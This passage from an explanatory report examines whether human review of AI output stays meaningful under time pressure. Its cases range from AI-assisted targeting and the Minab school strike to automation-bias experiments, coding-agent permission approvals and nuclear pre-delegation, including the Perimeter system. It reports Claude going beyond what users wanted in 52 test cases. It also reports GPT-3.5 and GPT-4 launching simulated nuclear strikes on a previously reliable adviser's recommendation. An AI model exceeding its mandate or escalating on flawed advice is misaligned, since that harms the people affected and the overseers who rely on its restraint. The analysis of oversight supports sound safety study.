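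Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, said AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which insiders said that Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow, though this is an informed judgement from outside the military rather than a measurement.

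### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) is the fullest reconstruction. The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base, and its building had belonged to the base until it was fenced off and converted more than a decade earlier.

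Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a research group in London, identified 157 people, including 123 children, and put the total between 157 and 168. A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. American news reports from March range from at least 165 (Michigan Public, 2026) to at least 175 (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to the Associated Press, or 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, an American television station. Airwars' count has the best support because the group matched deaths to named people, though Iran's restrictions on reporters and the internet made its work harder.

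Most accounts of the cause start with outdated information. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary military findings that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Officials told The Washington Post (2026) much the same. An official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who prepared targets did not know. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note went unnoticed partly because military computer systems did not share information.

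The accounts disagree more about AI's role. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much. Military Times reported that former military officials instead blamed the people who had supplied the software with outdated data. Palantir said there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's new focus on protecting civilians.

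These accounts may be compatible. Software can work as its makers intended and still put a school on a list of targets because it passes on a wrong label. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. If so, that person had authority over the strike, but the approval alone does not show that anybody checked the label.

It is harder to say whether a shortage of time caused the error. The school was among the first day's targets, so planners may have chosen it before the war began, without having to decide within minutes. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check a separate source, such as recent satellite pictures or the analyst's note, much as the officers in 1979 checked the sensors directly.

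Volume may have made that check less likely, especially with fewer people to do it. Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped work on updating the list of sites that forces must not attack. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing methods. On present evidence, Minab shows the danger of unchecked records more clearly than the danger of short review times.

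The Pentagon's findings could change that judgement, but it had not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. KEYT reported that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that officials then decided to look further into failures that went back years. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Cooper as saying that the inquiry was "coming to an end". President Trump said in June that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

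The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. An AI check could have caught the error at Minab if it compared the target records with recent images or analysts' notes, but it would probably have confirmed the mistake if it relied on the same outdated records.

### Can AI give people more time?

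AI can also give people more time to review decisions. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that well-designed automation could help officers process information and pass on orders faster, which would give leaders more time in a crisis. This argument concerns the detection, assessment and communication parts of the time budget, and it holds as long as nothing else changes.

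Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, said that in the war on Iran, AI cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. He may be overstating the benefit, since his own forces use the tool, but even a tenth of that saving could matter to a pilot flying towards an air defence battery.

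AI could save less time in missile warning. Marsh allowed only half a minute for the formal assessment, and software cannot make a missile come into a radar's view sooner. AI would help more by resolving doubtful alarms faster. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, about 40 per cent of alarms about a submarine attack stay unresolved when time runs out. If AI halved the average time officers need to resolve an alarm, that share would fall to about 16 per cent.

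One reply is that rivals speed up too, which shortens the time to harm. This objection is weak for ballistic missiles, because AI does not make them fly faster, but it is stronger for computer networks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 20 minutes to detect an intruder, 10 to assess the evidence, 5 to reach a manager and 5 to cut off the infected machines. If the intruder takes 48 minutes to spread, the manager has 8 minutes to decide. If the intruder takes 29, the company is 11 minutes too late. If AI then cuts detection and assessment to 2 minutes in total, the manager has 17 minutes, more than before the attackers sped up. The manager still could not stop the intruder who needed 27 seconds, because reaching the manager takes 5 minutes.

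Rivals can also create pressure to act early without attacking any faster. Horowitz and colleagues note that AI might help a country find its enemy's mobile missiles and submarines. An enemy who feared losing them might decide to launch earlier, even though the time needed to detect and assess an attack had not changed. The researchers also expect the countries most worried about their ability to retaliate to accept the riskiest kinds of automation.

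Commanders may also use the time AI saves to produce more targets instead of reviewing each one for longer. Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If AI halves the time needed to prepare a target and commanders then ask for twice as many, reviewers have no more time for each one than before.

The most serious objection is that people come to depend on the machine's summary. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) describes a human-written analysis that relied on false claims from an AI model. Horowitz and colleagues warn of the same danger in a crisis, when automation bias may lead people to surrender their judgement to the system. When this happens, the review window is no shorter, but software has already made the real judgement in the assessment step, and the leader's extra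 minutes add little new evidence.

In the running-score model from the previous section, four minutes of evidence with k at 1 give a separation of 2.0. If AI doubles the window to eight minutes but the reviewer sees only a summary that cuts k to 0.5, the separation falls to 0.5 × √8, or about 1.4. The reviewer would make more mistakes despite having twice as long to decide. An AI system that merged all the sensors into one display could save time on most days, but unless officers kept their direct line to the sensors, it could also remove the separate check that exposed the false alarm of November 1979.

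## How well people judge when they have seconds or minutes

In November 1979, American officers took about a minute to see that the missiles on their screens did not exist. They had a second source of data, they knew how to read it, and they were free to reject what the screens showed. People who review the output of AI systems often lack at least one of these advantages. Experiments show how often such reviewers make mistakes, and three air defence disasters show that trained military crews can make them too.

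### What a meaningful review requires

A manager who approves an invoice makes the payment safer only if the manager could have noticed a forgery and stopped it. To do that, the manager needs information from a source other than the AI agent's recommendation, the competence to interpret it, enough time to do so, and real power to refuse. A firm can test for each of these.

| Condition | How to test it | Sign that it is missing |
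|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Plant wrong recommendations among the right ones | The manager misses errors that the original documents would reveal |
| Competence | Have the manager judge invoices without a recommendation | Accuracy is close to guessing |
| Time | Repeat the test with a longer limit | Accuracy rises sharply |
| Power to refuse | Follow what happens after a refusal | The payment goes out anyway, or the manager suffers for refusing |

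A manager who refuses every invoice would catch every planted error, so the share of errors caught is not enough by itself to measure how well a reviewer judges. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses a stricter standard that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which people judged German market listings with AI advice, therefore counts separately how often people follow correct advice, override correct advice, follow wrong advice and override wrong advice. Counting only how often they agree with the AI would mix good decisions with bad ones.

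The test also needs enough planted errors. A manager who catches all 20 planted forgeries could still have a true miss rate of up to 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show the rate is below 5 per cent, the manager would have to catch about 60 in a row.

Whether an operator has the power to refuse is harder to judge from outside. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, note that an operator who overrides a machine may take the blame if the override goes wrong, while an operator who accepts bad advice can blame the machine. They also discuss press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza, in which anonymous sources said that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn, Horowitz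 and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. If the reports were right, the officers' own superiors caused the shortage of time and could have ended it by asking for fewer targets.

### A false nuclear warning from an AI adviser

One survey experiment put 113 people in roughly Petrov's position, where a machine warned of a nuclear attack but other evidence suggested there was none. Each participant had one minute and 45 seconds for each of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch, and decided whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system.

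After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants for whom the AI had worked well until then, 31.4 per cent launched a strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI adviser.

The AI's assessment supposedly drew on the same 25 indicators that participants could read themselves, so it gave them no new observations of North Korea. Participants could reasonably give the AI some weight after four good forecasts, but that record was a poor basis for starting a nuclear war.

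A third group had seen the AI fail once during the first four crises, when it gave a clearly excessive estimate for a low-risk case. Only 9.1 per cent of them launched in the fifth. Showing people a failure during training removed nearly all of the effect. But the failures in training and in the test were both exaggerated warnings, and a different kind of error might still have fooled the same people. Participants who had learned to distrust the AI might also have been slower to believe a correct warning, which would replace false alarms with misses.

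The experiment was small, and it tested the effect in only one crisis. The percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean 11 launches with the reliable AI, three with no AI and four after the failure. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human analyst, so people may have followed the AI as they would any confident adviser. Real officers might take more care because the stakes are real, but they might also trust the machine more because they would have seen years of correct reports, while the participants saw only four.

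The same experiment presented the crises to two older AI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without an AI adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With a previously reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. Newer models may do better, but a firm that uses a second AI as a reviewer should also test it with planted errors.

### Identifying aircraft in seven or ten seconds

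Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested much faster decisions with a much larger sample. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries either ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

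Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

These percentages are not error rates, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants got an average of 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. People who can't do a task alone have little reason to stick to their first answer, and their approval of a machine's answer is a weak check on it.

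Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

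The researchers suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it. Cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, but the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the description mentioned extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it said testing was still under way, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

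Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. This figure is probably too high. The analysis covers about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who kept an answer because the AI had just confirmed it.

### What time pressure adds

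Neither aircraft experiment can isolate the effect of time. In the nine-country survey, switching rose by about three percentage points in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and less visible aircraft.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) better isolates the effect of time pressure. The same 28 participants examined tissue images with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. The average score for how strongly the advice influenced their estimates rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure. The increase is modest, but chance alone would produce one this large in fewer than 2 out of 100 experiments. Participants who were more confident in their unaided judgement relied on the AI slightly less. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reliance, cites seven other studies as evidence that time pressure makes people depend more on outside tools, the earliest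 from 1993.

Relying more on a machine can be sensible. Suppose an AI is right in 98 per cent of cases and a hurried reviewer working alone would be right in 80 per cent. The reviewer would be right more often by accepting every recommendation than by ignoring the AI, but would catch none of the AI's errors. To be useful as a safeguard, the reviewer needs evidence good enough to pick out the 2 per cent of cases in which the AI is wrong.

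An AI's explanation of its suggestion does not reliably help people judge whether the suggestion is right. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people accepted more wrong suggestions when the AI gave written reasons for them. Highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. Written reasons can make an error more persuasive because they come from the same system that made it.

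Checking evidence from other sources takes time. For missile warning, Amoroso and colleagues argue that verifying an AI's report could use up the minutes the AI saved. They do not measure this, but if, for example, AI shortens the assessment by three minutes and a proper check takes four, the president has one minute less to decide than without the AI. Leaders may also not know that there is anything to check. Shanahan warns that generative AI could shape intelligence reports without anyone telling the people who use them, and wants analysts to disclose its use whenever their work supports nuclear planning.

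### Launch decisions in virtual reality

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt designed a virtual-reality simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, to make the pressure of a launch decision more realistic. A participant plays the president, learns that missiles are on their way, and has minutes to decide whether to launch American land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. A military aide presents three strike options.

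Weiner and Kütt collected data from students at Princeton University and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton SGS, the university's security programme that hosted the project. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of participants launched, often escalating the conflict, even when they had heard that the alarm might be false. Kütt gave a more extreme picture while the study was still under way, saying in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a press report reposted by ISPR, that most people chose to escalate and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner adds that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway.

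According to a seminar summary from Princeton SGS, the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an incoming strike. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the participants were not presidents and had no advisers they had known for years. Launching is also not necessarily irrational, since a participant might believe the warning and think that deterrence requires a response. Only one of the three studies was an experiment, and the other two were controlled observations. The better-supported finding is that many people launched although they felt they did not know enough. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, have deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews, so other researchers can check how participants reasoned.

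The list of options may also have influenced them. Weiner later ran a survey experiment in which some people saw only strike options and others also saw an explicit option not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when that option was listed. Most of the additional refusals apparently came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. These people could have refused even if the option had not been listed, but under pressure they would not have thought of it.

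Another survey, by the psychologist Paul Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and colleagues, found that adding a strike that would kill two million people to the options made one that would kill 100,000 look more acceptable. Some people who would otherwise have chosen no strike picked the smaller one. The person who draws up the options can therefore influence the decision without recommending anything. An AI agent that offers the shop's supervisor three ways to handle a suspicious refund has the same influence, so the screen should give "pay nothing yet" equal prominence.

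### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first seeing the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time.

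The ship's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft that was climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. An operator had probably picked up that code from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 had just left. The crew checked a timetable but did not find the flight, which had taken off 27 minutes late. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. The captain of a nearby American frigate had watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

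Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine's correct output. That is true of the crew as a whole, but the captain acted on spoken reports and does not seem to have known that the ship's data contradicted them. The inquiry pointed to stress and an unconscious tendency to make the data fit an expected attack. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July holiday, so the crew strongly expected an attack, and they had little time to correct that expectation. A reliable altitude reading would have helped more than another minute of listening to the same reports.

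On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's crew trusted Patriot's software, which had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

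The crew sent an electronic query to the Tornado and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. The battery was still waiting for its main communications equipment, so the crew could not see the full airspace picture that other units had. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have put the crew in great danger if the Tornado had really been a missile.

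On 2 April, a Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of leaving Patriot on its automatic settings. The base-rate effect also contributed. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion while Iraq fired very few missiles, so even a rare classification error was likely to put a friendly aircraft at risk.

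### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Coding agents provide much more data on quick approvals than air defence does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93 per cent.

Such a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because the right rate depends on how many requests deserve refusal. Suppose that ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those ten and approve 99 per cent. Two other reviewers each approve 97 per cent. One stops nine of the ten dangerous requests and also refuses 21 harmless ones, while the other refuses 30 at random and will probably stop none of the dangerous ones. Only a test with known errors can distinguish these two reviewers.

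Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. It also found that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do not click "yes" to everything. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another design, so this rate is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

Anthropic then hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users refuse about 3 per cent of all requests, so the tired testers did little better than someone refusing at random at that rate.

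The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who approve quickly could reach 50 requests sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. But even if the real catch rate were several times higher, many dangerous commands would go undetected.

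The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so adding a typical tester to the check would have raised the number of blocked commands to 943. If the testers and the check had made independent mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed therefore also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

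Careful human review is still useful despite these results. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. Anthropic said the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises users to review major changes to live systems themselves. A user who answers five approval requests a week can look at each one properly. At 100 requests a day, spending 30 seconds on each would take 50 minutes, and many users have avoided this. By June 2026, 62 per cent had at some point turned off the requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

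### When people can be both quick and accurate

People in many jobs judge situations quickly and accurately. Firefighters, pilots and nurses often recognise danger within seconds, and the officers who saw test data on their screens in March 1980 recognised it at once. If training can produce such skill, human control can still be meaningful when the review window is short.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict what will happen, and people must have had enough practice, with prompt feedback, to learn those cues. The officers in March 1980 met both conditions unusually well, because they knew that a test was due and had seen the same mistake four months before.

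Training can also make people quick at the wrong response. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but the British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training concentrated on recognising general types of threat instead of false alarms. The crew had therefore not practised the judgement they needed that night. The early-warning experiment supports this, because seeing the AI fail once changed people's decisions more than general advice to be careful probably would.

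Some AI emergencies are regular enough for reviewers to train for. An agent that tries to delete a live database leaves much the same signs each time, and a company can plant deletion commands among ordinary requests and tell reviewers immediately whether they caught them. Rare emergencies are harder to train for. A new version of a model may fail in ways the old one did not, and attackers deliberately avoid the signs reviewers have learned to look for. Feedback is often missing too, since a reviewer who approves a harmful change may not hear about it for months. Drills can partly make up for this, but only for failures that somebody has thought of.

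Staff can still practise a response to emergencies that they can't recognise. Nurses at the hospital with the AI network agent could learn to pause the agent whenever patient records behave strangely, and leave the diagnosis to engineers. That takes seconds and little expertise, but it suits only systems that staff can safely pause. If the AI system that balances a power grid behaves strangely, the operator has to work out whether stopping it would be worse than letting it run, and the fault may be one that nobody has seen before.

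## Authority given in advance to officers and to machines

The managers of a power grid could work out in advance which faults justify cutting off the AI system that balances it. They could write these down and authorise the operator on shift, or a piece of software, to cut the system off when one occurs, without asking anyone. This is pre-delegation, or authority given in advance to act under stated conditions. It moves most of the judgement to a time when people can consult experts and argue. In the emergency, the operator only has to decide whether the conditions hold.

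The people who write the conditions don't know the facts of the emergency. Commanders have long accepted this drawback. Feaver and Geers point out that for centuries naval officers sailed with written orders for what to do once nobody at home could reach them.

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower applied the same idea to nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), in late 1956 he let air defence forces use them against bombers attacking American territory, and in May 1957 he approved broader secret guidelines. By late 1959, officials had turned those guidelines into instructions for the heads of SAC and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between the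 Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

The instructions that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to SAC let a commander act only when there was clearly no time for the president, or a successor, to decide. The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach either of them. Retaliation also required confirmation, by procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred. In the version for the Atlantic, the Joint Chiefs told the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

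According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), Eisenhower tightened the wording of the instructions himself. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them. Another document released by the National Security Archive records his concern that these commanders not pass the authority further down without his approval.

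The instructions listed the kinds of major attack that allowed a nuclear response, so that a minor clash would not lead to one. But Burr notes that the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-led armies had overrun those forces in West Germany with tanks, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

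President Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964. The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) lists four situations.

| Situation | Duty to contact the president | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack | Nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea |
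| Imminent missile attack from the sea | The same | The same |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that has already happened | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort that does not endanger the commander's forces | Attack on the hostile forces, but not on the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom where time was shortest and a mistake would kill the fewest civilians. The memo attributes this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons against military forces alone was a much less serious decision. This fits the threshold rule described earlier, since weaker evidence is enough when a false alarm does less harm. But defensive use was still dangerous. Nuclear air defence weapons would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada, and sinking a submarine that was not about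 to fire could have started a war.

### Arguments for and against

The main argument for pre-delegation is that it prevents an enemy from disarming the country by killing the president or cutting the communication lines. It is also cheaper than building lines that could survive any attack. Feaver and Geers think it works better than relying on the president's legal successors, because an attack might kill many of them at once and few would be ready to run a nuclear war. Passing command down the military hierarchy could leave several people each believing they were in charge as communications failed and recovered. With pre-delegation, the president keeps the legal authority and decides how much of it to delegate.

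McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander facing a large Russian military action might start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Kennedy still left in place the instructions that gave commanders this authority in advance. Two years later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Yet McNamara recommended updated instructions to President Johnson in March 1964, so he may have come to think that having none would be worse.

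However careful the wording, an officer equipped to send a lawful launch order can also send an unlawful one that looks genuine. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian militaries each held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, although many people believed that the codes had to come from the president.

A commander may also read the conditions loosely. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then the head of SAC, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. The later instructions to SAC allowed retaliation only after a nuclear attack. LeMay might not have acted as he said, but his remark shows why Eisenhower wanted an official to brief the commanders in person, so that they all understood the instructions the same way.

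Conditions can also go out of date. An American plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended changing it to allow a response against only one of them. By then the two countries had been open rivals for years. Under the old plan, a Soviet attack could have led the United States to destroy China as well.

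No commander ever used the authority, even though it was in force during the Cuban missile crisis. This is only weak evidence that the arrangement was safe, because the conditions for using the authority never arose. The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least part of it in 1976, but Blair wrote that some version lasted until at least the mid-1980s. It is not publicly known whether any of it remains.

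### When states hand over the ability to launch

Eisenhower's instructions dealt mainly with authority. Narang instead groups states by when the people holding the weapons become physically able to use them, whoever has the authority.

| When the state hands over the ability | Narang's examples | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | The United States in the Cold War, British missile submarines, probably France | Complacency, and a small risk that adds up over the years |
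| Early in a crisis | Pakistan, North Korea, possibly India | Central control weakens suddenly, and inexperienced crews handle the weapons under stress |
| In the middle of a war | South Africa, and Israel for most of the Cold War | The forces may never have handled the weapons before |
| Late in a war, perhaps after a nuclear strike | China | The order may not get through |

When a nuclear state delegates is more informative than whether it does, because all of them delegate eventually, almost by definition. Someone must be able to launch a missile before it can be launched. Pakistan appears to keep tight central control in peacetime, with its weapons in storage and not ready to fire. If India mobilised, Pakistan might send short-range missiles towards the front with few physical locks. Someone who saw only the peacetime arrangements would greatly underestimate the risk. But Narang infers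 much of this from each country's strategy, because governments closely guard the details of their command systems.

Companies face a similar choice about when to grant authority. A hospital could let its AI network agent shut down parts of the network at any time, or grant that authority only once an attack has begun. Waiting reduces the everyday risk of a mistaken shutdown, but staff would have to grant the authority during an emergency, using a procedure they may never have practised.

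### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union gave machines a larger role in its advance arrangements. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Cold War arms race, said in an interview with Daily Kos (2009) that the system known as Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, originated in the late 1970s. Soviet leaders had begun to fear that a nuclear strike would kill them before they could respond.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a book on Russian nuclear forces, describes how the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could retaliate without a final order from its top leaders. These are the steps when Perimeter transmits the launch order.

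1. In a crisis, or on the first signs of an attack, the supreme commander puts the forces on full readiness and authorises retaliation in advance.
2. Equipment confirms that the command centre has lost contact with the supreme commander.
3. Sensors detect seismic shocks and other effects of nuclear explosions on national territory.
4. If all these conditions hold, officers at the central command centre or a reserve centre can order the launch with their own codes.
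5. Special command rockets take off and broadcast the order for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields.
6. Missiles in silos can launch on this signal without any action by their crews.

The best evidence concerns the command rockets. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Russians who had designed and operated the system later told Blair that the first missile had relayed a launch order to the second, and American officials confirmed key details. The test indicates that a rocket could relay a launch order, but does not show who or what would have given that order in a war.

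Accounts differ on whether a person made the final decision to launch. Blair wrote in a 1993 article that a small team carried out some mechanical steps, but the equipment itself formed the launch order once it detected explosions and lost contact with the general staff. According to the book chapter, designers planned an automatic mode that would launch the rockets unless somebody stopped it within a set time. Planners rejected this mode because they feared that nobody would be able to stop it, and the Soviet Union apparently never deployed it. Barrett also describes a human operator in a bunker who makes the final decision.

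So a person probably made the final decision, and the popular picture of a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself has the weakest support. But the accounts are not independent, because both the chapter and Barrett draw on a later study by Blair. There is also almost no information about the Russian command system, according to the chapter's notes. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* says a Russian news agency has since reported that Perimeter was modernised, but that report does not establish how automatic the system is.

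The operator in the bunker might not be much of a safeguard. Barrett imagines terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb near Moscow during a crisis with the United States. The operator feels the blast, loses contact with headquarters, and sees on the console that all the launch conditions are met. The operator would have no way to tell from inside the bunker that the United States had not attacked. A large meteorite could also set off the sensors. About once a year, an object from space explodes somewhere on Earth with the energy of at least 20,000 tons of TNT, though it would pose this danger only if it exploded near the sensors while the system was active and communications were down.

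Perimeter may nevertheless have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who trusts it can activate it after a warning and wait, because the country can still retaliate if the leader dies. A false satellite alarm like the one in 1983 would not cause Perimeter to launch, because it requires that nuclear explosions have occurred. According to Barrett, some analysts therefore consider Perimeter less dangerous than launch on warning. Their argument is strong if leaders switch the system on only in a crisis, though communication links are also most likely to fail then for reasons other than an attack.

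Blair called American pre-delegation a version of the same doomsday machine, one that relied more on officers. Officers can notice that an apparent attack makes no sense, as Petrov did, but they can also stretch their instructions, as LeMay seemed willing to do. A simple machine applies the conditions exactly as its designers wrote them, including any mistakes.

### Automatic defence of computer networks

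Feaver and Geers considered in 2017 whether commanders who defend computer networks should also be given authority in advance. Pre-delegation is favoured by the fact that cyber attacks move quickly, often use new methods, and require expertise that political leaders lack. But it is hard to write precise conditions for an attack nobody has imagined, so the instructions might have to be looser than those for nuclear weapons.

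They saw two reasons for caution about pre-delegation. Cyber attacks do far less damage than nuclear war, so there is less to gain from accepting its risks, and it is often hard to tell who is responsible for an attack. In 2008, malicious code from a flash drive entered US Central Command's systems, and investigators could not establish for certain who had sent it. The Pentagon banned flash drives throughout its operations, which it could do without identifying the attacker, but it would have needed to know who the attacker was to retaliate.

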